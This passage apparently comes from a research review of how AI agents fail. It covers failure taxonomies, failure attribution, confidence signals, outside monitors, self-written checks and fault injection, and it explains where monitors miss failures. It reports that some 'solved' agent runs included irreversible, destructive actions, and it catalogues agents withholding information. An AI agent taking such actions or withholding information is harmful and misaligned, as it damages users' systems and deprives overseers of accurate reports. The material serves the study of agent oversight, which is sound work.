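where *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators each assign a class to 10 of 100 traces, and seven of these are the same. They agree on 94 traces, which sounds excellent, but chance alone would give 82%. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.67.

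The annotators' kappa was only 0.24 in the first round, then rose to 0.92 and 0.84 in the next two. The paper reports the average of those two, 0.88, for MAST. These rounds covered few traces, and the annotators had just rewritten the definitions together, so newcomers who had only the written definitions would probably agree less.

A language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems, with these results:

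| Group | Class | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
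| | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

The four most common classes account for just over half of the labels. The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of labels rather than runs, and a run with five labels counts five times as much as a run with one. The models used in the agents included GPT-4 and Claude 3, and current agents may well fail in different proportions.

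### One failed login

Cemri and colleagues use the following run to illustrate withheld information, but several classes can apply to it. A supervisor agent asks a phone agent to retrieve contact information, which requires a login. The other labels below come from applying MAST's definitions to the remaining steps.

| What happens | Possible label |
|---|---|
| The supervisor tells the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username | None, because the supervisor hasn't seen the documentation |
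| The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username must be a phone number | None |
| It tries the email address anyway, and the login fails | Acting against one's own reasoning |
| It doesn't tell the supervisor about the required format | Withholding information |
| The supervisor doesn't ask why the login failed | Failing to ask for clarification |
| Further login attempts fail | Repeating steps |

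The trace ends with a series of failed logins, so someone reading only that part might classify the failure as "repeating steps" and add a limit on retries, which would make the run fail sooner. Making the phone agent report what it read would be more likely to fix the problem.

### Two later schemes

MAST covers multi-agent systems, but many failures involve a single agent and its tools. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) presents a broader taxonomy of 65 failure types in 16 families, based on 397 failure records in research papers and 1,196 episodes from GitHub. It also classifies each failure by the stage of the work, the capability involved and the source, which can be the agent, something outside it or both.

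The most useful addition is the source of the failure, which can be the agent, outside conditions or both. When a tool call fails, the agent is at fault if it made up a wrong argument, but not if its request was valid and the external service was down. The agent and the service both contributed if the service returned a malformed reply and the agent didn't check it. Among the GitHub episodes, Li and colleagues attributed 51.7% to the agent, 47.5% to outside conditions and under 1% to both.

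Failures of external tools and interfaces make up 26.3% of the GitHub episodes and 2.8% of the records from papers, while planning failures make up 0.7% and 8.1%, respectively. Li and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as rates in real use. A programmer can paste the error message from a broken interface into a bug report, but a poor plan may produce nothing anyone would report.

A smaller scheme, from Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, has ten classes sorted by where the failure appears:

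| Dimension | Classes |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Wrong context, missing context, overlooked context, instructions not followed |
| Control flow | Continuing after the task is done, stopping too early, looping |
| Action | Action contradicts the reasoning, tool called incorrectly, error while the tool runs |

To test diagnostic tools, Bi and colleagues took successful runs and planted one of these faults in each, keeping only the runs that then failed. This gave them 303 runs, each with a known faulty step and fault class. Eyuboglu and colleagues similarly planted weaknesses to test slice discovery. Because Bi and colleagues planted the classes in roughly equal numbers, the collection can't show which are common in practice.

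A language model given the whole run and the list of classes named the right class only 18 to 21% of the time. AgentScope, the researchers' own tool, did so 42 to 46% of the time. It converts the run into a graph of steps and checks for each class separately, for example by testing whether an action fits the purpose stated just before it. AgentScope has some advantage in this test because its checks follow the same ten definitions as the planted faults.

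### Agreement, coverage and repairs

High agreement is easier to reach with few classes. When a second annotator labelled 150 of the GitHub episodes without seeing the earlier labels, kappa was 0.65 for the type of failure and 0.71 for its source. Both are lower than MAST's 0.88, but the annotator had to choose among 65 types and had not helped to write them. Kappa was between 0.3 and 0.4 in a pilot that used earlier definitions.

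More classes give better coverage. Li and colleagues estimate that 63% of their GitHub episodes belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. However, when they examined 50 episodes individually, they judged that 39 didn't fit MAST, while their general mapping implied 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, a kappa of only about 0.32, so careful people can disagree about whether a taxonomy covers a failure.

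Coverage also depends on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context and work for different people. Three MAST classes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) assume a shared process, so they have no counterpart in these systems. Other failures don't fit any single MAST class. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, agents estimating the outcome of a prediction market settled on a midpoint to reach agreement.

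The classes should also be separable. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of 0.17 to 0.32 between the occurrence of MAST's three groups in the same runs, so the groups overlap but are far from interchangeable. A class can be distinct and still have little to do with failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs of three models. Incorrect verification distinguished the failed runs best, appearing in 66% of failed and 14% of successful runs for Gemini-3-Flash, and in 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the difference follows from the definition, because any run that checks a wrong answer and accepts it counts as incorrect verification.

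For an engineer, the main reason to separate two classes of failure is that they need different repairs. "Missing context" and "overlooked context" are worth separating because an agent that never received a fact needs the fact, while one that overlooked it may need a shorter input. Cemri and colleagues tried repairs on ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer roles raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. Reorganising the agents to continue until their work passed a final check raised the rate to 40.6%. Most tasks still failed with either repair, so removing a common class of mistake doesn't guarantee a working system.

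### How labelling errors distort the counts

The shares in the MAST table depend on how accurately OpenAI's o1, a language model, assigned the labels. With worked examples in its prompt, o1 agreed with the human annotators on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the labels that the humans had assigned, and 83% of the labels it assigned were right. These figures imply that it wrongly added a class to about 3% of the runs that didn't have it.

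If those rates were the same for every class, the labeller would report these shares:

| True share of runs with the class | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 6.6% |
| 15% | 14% |
| 40% | 33% |

A rare class would look more than three times as common as it is, because most of its labels would be false alarms. In practice, the labeller's error rates probably differ between classes. If it regularly mistook "drifting away from the task" for "disobeying the task specification", the overall kappa might hardly change, but an engineer using the labels would fix the wrong problem.

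The distortion can be corrected if the error rates are known. If the labeller finds a share *r* of the true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the true share is

(reported share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Estimating *r* and *f* for each class requires a random sample of runs labeled by people. If a class occurs in 1% of runs, a sample of 100 runs would contain about one case, which is far too few.

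Li and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, as a second reviewer for all their records and took the majority vote of three runs. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that the model repeats, but the final counts used labels that a person had settled by checking the original evidence, and a second human annotator did a blind check.

On the GitHub failure types, the model agreed with the main annotator with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.65 between the two people. The model may not have been more reliable, because keyword searches and language models had proposed candidate labels during the work, and people tend to agree with suggestions they see. The 0.65 came from a blind check, so it is better evidence of how reproducible the labels are.

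*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a similar limit, with a kappa of 0.76 against human labels for the best of four automated judges, and warns that pooling judges doesn't by itself make them reliable. It recommends recording automatic labels separately from diagnoses that a person has signed. When the evidence fits several causes, it recommends the label "unresolved", which serves as a reject option for diagnoses. It also recommends ruling out faults in the test before blaming the agent, because a broken test or a missing permission can make a correct action look wrong. A labeller that assumes the agent failed will then assign that action to a failure class.

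### Finding the step that caused the failure

A failure's class identifies the kind of error but not the step where it occurred. For agents, failure attribution means finding the step whose error caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if replacing it with a correct action, while leaving the earlier steps alone and adjusting the later ones to be correct too, would make the run succeed. The earliest decisive mistake is treated as the cause.

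The definition assumes that everything after the mistake is corrected too, so the earliest decisive mistake will usually be the first mistake. Bi and colleagues object that a capable agent may notice an early mistake and recover from it, so the first mistake may not be what made the run fail. AgentScope instead looks for the mistake that best explains the bad outcome. Two tools can therefore identify different steps in the same run, each correctly by its own definition.

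Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion, so even a perfect method might not match every label.

The researchers tested three ways for a language model, GPT-4o, to search a log:

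- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- Step by step: it reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

The last two methods accumulate errors. If the model wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps and the real mistake is at step 30, a step-by-step search gets that far only 0.95²⁹, or 23%, of the time. A binary search through 64 steps needs six decisions, and if each is right 80% of the time, all six are right 26% of the time. (The 5% and 80% are invented.)

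GPT-4o got these results without being given the correct answer to the task. The short runs came from automatically generated systems and had at most 10 steps. The long runs came from a hand-built system called Magentic-One and had up to 130 steps.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
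| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On short runs, all three methods found the faulty step less often than a random guess would. Providing the correct answer to the task raised the step-by-step search's accuracy to 25.5%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method found almost none of the faulty steps. A combined method, which first named the agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps, found 12.3% of the faulty steps in long runs, but it used almost nine times as much text as a single reading.

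The methods did better in aggregate. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. This could help a developer decide what to work on, but it is weak evidence of skill, because a labeller that chose the web-browsing agent every time would get the same result. Bi and colleagues left out agent-level accuracy partly because guessing a frequent agent can score well.

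Newer models are much better at identifying the step where a run went wrong. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, repeated the step-by-step search with models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The best step-level accuracy was 52% on short runs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39% on long ones (Claude Opus 4.8). The paper describes the commercial models as only modestly better than much smaller ones on long runs, but it reports accuracies of 25 to 39% for the commercial models and 0 to 11% for the smaller ones. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs. With 28 runs, the true value behind 39% could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%, so the ranking of the leading models means little.

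AgentScope's best results on the full benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3.2, were 38% on short runs and 26% on long ones. Bi and colleagues also report up to 78% on short runs, but there they count any answer within three steps of the right one as correct. Short runs have at most ten steps, so this range can cover most of the run.

### Changing the step and rerunning the task

An attribution is a claim about cause. An engineer can check it with a repair test, which means correcting the suspected step and letting the agents continue from there. Zhang and colleagues' definition describes such a correction, but the experts who labelled Who&When judged its effect by reading the logs. According to Zheng and colleagues, DoVer (Ma and colleagues, 2026) intervenes in runs to verify suspected causes.

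A real repair test is stricter than the thought experiment because nobody corrects the later steps. If the agents make another mistake afterwards, the run can still fail even though the suspected step was a cause of the original failure. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence against the diagnosis.

A successful repair can mislead too, because agents behave partly at random and the same run might succeed on a second attempt without it. The test needs a comparison group that restarts from the same point with the original step unchanged. Suppose 15 of 20 repaired runs succeed, compared with 6 of 20 unrepaired ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in a hundred times. If 14 of the unrepaired runs had succeeded instead of 6, the suspected step would hardly matter.

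The correction must also fix only the step being tested. If an engineer replaces a bad search query with the final answer, nearly any run will succeed, whichever step was at fault. And some steps can't be replayed, for instance because the agent has already sent an email or a web page has changed.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a related method, differential testing, which changes one part of the setup (the agent, the surrounding software or the environment) and keeps the others fixed. If the failure disappears when the same agent runs in a fresh environment, searching the log for the agent's mistake was probably the wrong approach.

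### Do models encode the faulty step without reporting it?

A better automatic guess about which step to test would save many of the reruns that repair tests require. Zheng and colleagues asked whether models hold information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. They gave failed runs to seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the end of each step. They then trained a probe on these activations to separate faulty steps from the rest, and took the step with the highest score as its prediction.

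| Method | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts for each model | 11 to 24% | 4 to 18% |
| Probe | 37 to 48% | 18 to 29% |
| Grafting | 22 to 38% | 11 to 29% |

Zheng and colleagues call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The evidence for a gap is fairly good, but "knows" may be too strong. The probe was trained on labelled examples, which the prompted models did not have, so it could have learned patterns in the benchmark, such as which agents usually err or how early mistakes tend to come, even if the model had not identified what went wrong. A classifier given only each step's position and agent would show how much of the accuracy comes from such patterns. The researchers also tried a probe at every layer, and picking the best of dozens of probes on 28 runs would inflate the result.

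Grafting tests whether the model can use the information itself. Attention heads are small units that determine which parts of the text a model draws on. The researchers looked for heads that focused mostly on the faulty step in the training runs, and for heads that most influenced which step number the model wrote. In a new run, the method selects a step by a vote among the first group and pushes the second group towards writing that step's number.

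For all seven models, grafting found the faulty step more often than any of the prompts, though usually less often than the probe. Grafting needs labelled runs to select the heads but not to analyse a new run. Like the probe, it requires access to the model's internals. With the best of these methods, a small model did no better than GPT-5.6 Terra did on short runs when simply asked. The study probed only the small models, so it is unknown whether probes would help a model as strong as Terra.

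## Detecting an agent's failure before its task ends

Failure attribution begins after a run has failed. A detector that works during the run could avoid wasting resources on the remaining steps or stop a harmful action, but it has to assess an attempt that may still change direction. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether measures of uncertainty can detect failure during a run, using agents that research difficult questions on the web. An agent's stated confidence predicted failure well at the end of a run, but only slightly better than chance halfway through.

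### Scoring a run at successive points

The researchers used five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each agent could search the web and read pages, using up to 80 tool calls. The questions came from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find online; a Chinese counterpart; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Each model tried each question eight times and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call.

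Runs differ in length, so the researchers divided each run of at least 11 steps into tenths. At each point they used only what had happened so far to predict whether the final answer would be right. They averaged the AUROC across the 15 combinations of model and question collection. Stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.60 halfway through, less than 0.70 after 90% of the run, and 0.85 at the end. Four measures based on token probabilities did worse throughout. Combining all five in a trained classifier didn't help, and using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62.

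The difference matters most for false alarms. On average 62% of runs failed, and flagging runs below a confidence threshold would have had roughly these results:

| Rule | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Half-way, confidence below 80 | 62% | 48% |
| Half-way, confidence below 90 | 96% | 88% |
| At the end, confidence below 80 | 46% | 4% |
| At the end, confidence below 90 | 76% | 17% |

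The final scores ranked the runs well but were not calibrated. In the researchers' calibration test, confidence averaged 77% halfway through the runs and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Even with the stricter threshold of 90 at the end, about a third of the accepted answers would be wrong.

### Why early confidence predicts so little

In one BrowseComp question, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a Nobel-winning student, then for all the clues together. Over four searches, its confidence fell from 70 to 55. The fourth search led to the right answer, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95. A rule that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60 would have ended this run at the fourth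 search.

Li, Yu and colleagues call such a change of direction path switching. They counted switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach", and found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. A confidence score from before a switch refers to a line of search that the agent later dropped. In BrowseComp runs by the model GLM-4.7, the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.57 just before the last switch, depending on question difficulty, and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it.

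This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, where confidence might become more predictive for other reasons. Comparing them with equally late steps in runs without a switch would help separate the effect of switching from the effect of being near the end. Switches were much less common on Humanity's Last Exam, at 1.3 per run, yet early confidence was a weak predictor there too. That count may include short runs that the AUROC analysis left out.

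The wording of the request was another possible cause. During a run, the researchers asked agents how likely the next action was to retrieve useful information, and an agent can judge that correctly and still finish with a wrong answer. They therefore asked one model for the probability that its current path would lead to the correct answer. Its scores were still weak until near the end of the run, so the wording explains at most part of the problem.

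### An outside monitor

For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the researchers also had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read the log of the run so far and look for signs of trouble such as repeated unsuccessful searches. The AUROC of the two signals changed as follows:

| Share of the run completed | Outside monitor | Stated confidence | Monitor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.622 | 0.555 | 0.067 |
| 30% | 0.663 | 0.584 | 0.079 |
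| 50% | 0.680 | 0.560 | 0.120 |
| 70% | 0.727 | 0.584 | 0.143 |
| 90% | 0.767 | 0.701 | 0.066 |
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.933 | −0.127 |

Halfway through a run, the agent often has no answer to assess, but it already has a record of searches. Failed searches are modest evidence that the run is going badly, and this evidence accumulates. At the end, the agent has a specific answer to compare with the clues in the question. A name that fits all the clues is probably right, however many searches it took to find. The monitor had no access to the final answer, so it still had to rely on the search history, and a run with many failed searches can still produce a correct answer. This probably explains why the agent's stated confidence became a better predictor than the monitor by the end of the run.

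The researchers present this as an illustration, and it covers only one agent and one set of questions. The monitor was also a newer model than the agent, so its early advantage may come partly from greater ability.

Early predictions can also look accurate because some tasks are harder than others. A monitor that flagged every run on a hard question and none on an easy one could have a high AUROC even if it couldn't predict which of eight runs on the same question would fail. It could help an operator decide which questions to give up on, but not which runs to restart. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

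Predictors trained on agents' runs can do much better than the agents' stated confidence. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained simple classifiers on the actions and observations from runs of a single task, and these predicted the outcomes of other runs of that task with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Their larger model, Precog-RM, needs only a few examples of a new task and can predict success confidently long before a run ends. Using it to stop unpromising runs during training saved up to 47% of the computation with comparable final performance. Wrongly stopping a run does little harm in training, but when the agent is working for a user, it could deprive them of a correct answer.

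Training such a predictor requires deciding when a failed run began to fail. If every step of a failed run counts as a warning sign, the predictor learns to flag early steps that were sound. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) avoids this by dating the failure from the first critical error that the agent did not correct.

### What a late warning is worth

A late warning that a research agent may have failed is still useful because searching and reading pages leave almost nothing to undo. Li, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of using an agent's confidence. In the first, the agent stopped and reconsidered whenever its confidence fell below 80 during a run. In the second, the agent gave a final answer and, if its confidence was below 90, restarted the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps,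 with both models tested and on all three question sets.

Coding agents change files and settings as they work, so a restart may begin with changes left by the failed attempt. Early confidence was more informative on TerminalBench 2.0, a collection of 89 command-line tasks, than on BrowseComp. Halfway through a run, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Agents switched paths in half of the TerminalBench runs, compared with 87% on BrowseComp. The researchers suggest that lasting changes make it harder to abandon a bad approach, so early doubts are more likely to matter later.

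A confidence score given at the end of a task comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup. Predicting whether the task will succeed isn't enough either, because *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that some runs counted as solved had included irreversible, destructive actions. The same study found that when coding agents overlook a mistake, they often recover because error messages and other feedback expose it. Agents that operate a computer's screen more often notice a mistake but stay stuck. For an irreversible action, the useful check comes immediately before it, when a person or program can still refuse permission.

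### Confidence at the first wrong step

If an agent's confidence fell at its first mistake, the agent could be stopped there, which would be better still. Theron (2026) tested whether confidence falls this way in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, using school and competition maths problems and four models of 7 to 14.7 billion parameters. After each step of a solution, the model stated its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was correct.

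Theron collected 15,200 attempts and kept problems that a model solved some of the time but not always. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, used the reference solutions to find the first wrong step, without seeing the confidence scores. On a public test set it identified the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions. This left 2,017 attempts with a known first error:

| Model | Confidence in the solution at the first error | Average confidence in correct attempts | Drop of 10 points or more at the error | Same drop at matching steps of correct attempts | AUROC |
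|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 95.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

The AUROC in the last column compares only steps at the same position in a solution. Theron counts every step from the first error onwards as off track, so later steps are more likely to be off track. The step number alone had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, better than any confidence score.

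The models also gave nearly the same probability of being right for the latest step as for the whole solution so far, although the chance of an error grows with each step. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right if the earlier steps are right, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

### Inserting doubt from outside

Theron then cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced the model's confidence scores with 95% or 10%, and let it continue. The number 10% contained no information about what was wrong. For comparison, Theron did the same after correct steps. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer with each score:

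| Model | After a wrong step, 95% / 10% | After a correct step, 95% / 10% | Share of warnings that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% / 27.5% | 92.6% / 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% / 20.8% | 81.8% / 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% / 8.4% | 69.7% / 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% / 24.5% | 93.8% / 75.7% | 45% |

After the low score, all four models corrected more errors but also abandoned more correct reasoning. An outside monitor that inserts doubt therefore helps only if enough of its warnings are correct. For Llama, a correct warning gains 10.2 percentage points and a false one loses 13.0, so the share of correct warnings must exceed 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%.

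That threshold is probably too lenient, because it is based on comparing the inserted doubt with an inserted score of 95%. With its own scores left in place, Llama recovered from 13.4% of the errors, so a warning would raise recovery by only 7.4 points. If a false warning does as much harm as before, about 64% of warnings must be right.

Explicitly telling the models to re-examine their work when confidence was below 50% raised the correction rate to about 38% for Qwen and Phi-4 and 33% for Llama. But with the same instruction, Llama succeeded only 53% of the time after correct steps with the low score, compared with 76% with the high one.

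Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, then 23% of solutions with an error at step six get at least one false alarm before that step. Theron treats this as an extra loss of 22.6 percentage points, which is too high because a false alarm doesn't always ruin a solution. If each false alarm caused a loss of 13 points, as with Llama, the average loss would be about 3 points.

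Phi-4 is twice the size of the smallest models and was no better at detecting its errors, but this is weak evidence about much larger models. Theron tested no models with 70 billion parameters or more and no reasoning models trained to backtrack. The larger models' confidence early in a run was uninformative in *Last Step Matters*, but that study measured whether confidence predicted the final outcome, not whether it fell at a particular mistake. A large model might detect more errors, respond differently to inserted doubt, or both.

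The experiment also doesn't establish why these models fail to report their errors. The same model might find a mistake if asked to check the finished step in a new conversation. Theron did not test this, or whether the model's token probabilities changed at the error. When doubt was inserted, the models sometimes repaired a solution, but they also abandoned correct steps, which suggests that they often can't identify which steps need repair.

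### Checks that agents write for their own programs

An agent can also write an ordinary program for a recurring job and leave it to run without a language model. If the program's surroundings change and it stops working, only a check built into the program can call the agent back. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested the checks that agents write.

The researchers used the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated web service that needs more or fewer servers as demand changes, and AppWorld, where the task is to compile a daily report from several apps. Agents improved their programs until the programs scored well. The researchers then froze the programs and changed something in the environment, such as what an action does or how an app formats its replies. They kept only changes that left the task possible. Separate AI sessions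 that had not seen the programs wrote most of the changes.

Each unit paired a program with a change to its environment. The program ran ten times in the original environment and ten times in the changed one. The unit counted as failing if the program's average score in the changed environment was less than half its original score, and as working otherwise. A detector missed a failing unit if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the ten runs.

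For comparison, a simple outcome rule raised an alarm whenever a run had less than half the usual number of successes, such as rescues in Seaquest. These are the results for programs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

| Domain (failing units) | Missed, own checks | Missed, outcome rule | Alarms on working units, own checks | Alarms on working units, outcome rule | Alarms on unchanged runs, own checks | Alarms on unchanged runs, outcome rule |
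|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (168) | 52% | 7% | 23% | 11% | 21% | 5% |
| Kangaroo (22) | 55% | 9% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Web service (25) | 64% | 8% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AppWorld (28) | 89% | not available | 0% | not available | 0% | not available |
| Craftax (8) | 0% | 25% | 32% | 7% | 10% | 0% |

The percentages are uncertain because some domains had few programs and few kinds of change. For Kangaroo, the 95% interval for the share of failures that the program's own checks missed is 13% to 91%. The outcome rule also had an advantage because it used 20 normal runs of each program as a reference. In AppWorld, the rule can't work because the program has no way to check whether its report is correct.

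A correct check can miss a failure, as it did in one program for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers. The check tested whether touching a diver increased the number on board. After a change made the divers swim away, the submarine never touched one, so there was nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero, with no alarms in ten games.

When Cao and colleagues added an explanation to the Seaquest instructions that only an alarm could call the agents back, the share of failures that new Codex programs missed fell from 69% to 6%. All these programs now included a deadline for making progress, and without the deadlines they would have missed 70%. In AppWorld, the explanation lowered Codex's misses from 95% to zero because its programs began comparing the apps' answers to different requests for the same information. Three open models still missed 84 to 100% of AppWorld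 failures with the explanation.

### Why a detector needs working and unchanged cases

A detector that raises an alarm on every run would get a perfect score on a test that includes only failing runs. Adding unchanged runs to the test would expose this flaw, but it would not expose a detector that raises an alarm after any change, even a harmless one.

Cao and colleagues built a detector with that weakness, a general monitor that learned the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 runs and raised an alarm when a program went outside them. In Seaquest, it missed only 5% of the failures and flagged only 3% of the unchanged runs, but it also flagged 69% of the working units. Across all the Seaquest programs, only 36% of the changed units it flagged were failures, compared with 82% for the outcome rule on the programs with checks.

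Whether this many alarms is acceptable depends on their cost. The researchers replayed ten-day Seaquest deployments in which a harmful change came before the fourth day and an alarm could call the agent to repair the program. Without a call, the program achieved 35% of its usual total. Calls triggered by the program's own checks raised this to 46%, calls triggered by the general monitor raised it to 81%, and a call on the day of the change raised it to 86%. With the program's own checks, replacing the agent with a perfect repairer would have added only one percentage point, because the checks so often failed to raise an alarm.

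These replays included only harmful changes, so they don't account for unnecessary calls. For the web service, the researchers also included harmless changes. The general monitor called the agent in 83% of deployments, and the program's own checks did so in 42%. The general monitor still achieved more unless each call was counted as a loss of at least 3.7 days of the program's work.

### Planting errors in audit documents

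Cao and colleagues' changes are a form of fault injection, the deliberate introduction of a known fault to see whether a detector responds. A tester can also plant errors in the material an agent works on, as Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) did in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, using invented financial documents for an audit that looks for unrecorded bills.

The test used sets of ten documents, including invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, for 120 fictional companies. The system processed a clean set for every company and, for 100 of them, also a set with one planted error, giving 220 runs. The errors were wrong totals, unit prices, quantities, supplier details or dates, at four levels of difficulty.

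Monitors differed in scope, meaning what they compared:

| Scope | What the monitor examines | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Within a run | Documents and processing steps in one run | 10,136 |
| Across runs | One run compared with all the others | 97 |
| Structural | Whether the system processed every expected document | 220 |

A monitor's scope limits which failures it can find. A defect that affects every run equally does not stand out in a comparison across runs, but a rule applied to each document can still detect it. If all the steps in a run are slow, the run may look normal when examined alone, so a comparison with other runs is more likely to reveal the slowness.

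The monitors could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because the planted errors made no visible difference on top of the system's existing defects. One known defect made the system read every document as an invoice, which alone produced about 46 findings per run. Another prevented it from comparing related documents.

One monitor raised an alarm on every run with a planted error, but it also raised an alarm on every clean run, so its alarms provided no evidence of a planted error. Without the clean runs, someone could have reported a detection rate of 100% and missed this problem.

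### From 10,453 findings to 23

The monitors produced 10,453 findings, or about 48 per run. Checking them all would take about 870 hours, at an assumed five minutes each. Boston and colleagues assigned each finding a severity and sent only the 243 more serious ones to people, who would need about 20 hours to check them.

The structural monitor produced 220 of those 243 findings because of a miscount unrelated to the audit system. The simulator had counted hidden files created by macOS, so the monitor expected 20 documents in each run instead of 10. Without those 220, only 23 findings for human review remain. The paper identifies the miscount as an artefact but elsewhere still describes the resulting findings as a gap in the system.

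The workload did fall, but this doesn't show that people would see the right findings, since none of the monitors distinguished the planted errors. The severity rules also sent the roughly 10,000 findings from the misread documents to automatic tracking, although a system that reads every document as an invoice needs urgent repair. Grouping repeated findings into one report would have reduced the workload while still alerting someone to the defect.

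### How far can planted errors stand in for natural ones?

Testers know the location and cause of the errors they plant, but they can plant only errors they have thought of. Boston and colleagues planted one error per set and used five types, while real documents may contain several related errors or a type nobody planted. The result can also depend on who designs the faults. In the Seaquest study, the programs' own checks missed 39% of failures under changes the researchers wrote and 59% under changes from the separate AI sessions. The two groups of changes may have differed in other ways, but a detector's score clearly depends on which faults are selected.

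Errors are also usually far more common in tests that plant them than in real use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty runs and raises an alarm on 5% of correct ones. If half of the test runs contain an error, about 95% of its alarms are right. If only 1% of real runs contain an error, about 15% of its alarms are right, and reviewers have to check about 6.5 alarms for every error they find.

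To measure how well a detector catches natural errors, a tester still needs a random sample of real runs, including those without an alarm. If that sample contains only ten errors and the detector catches nine, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.
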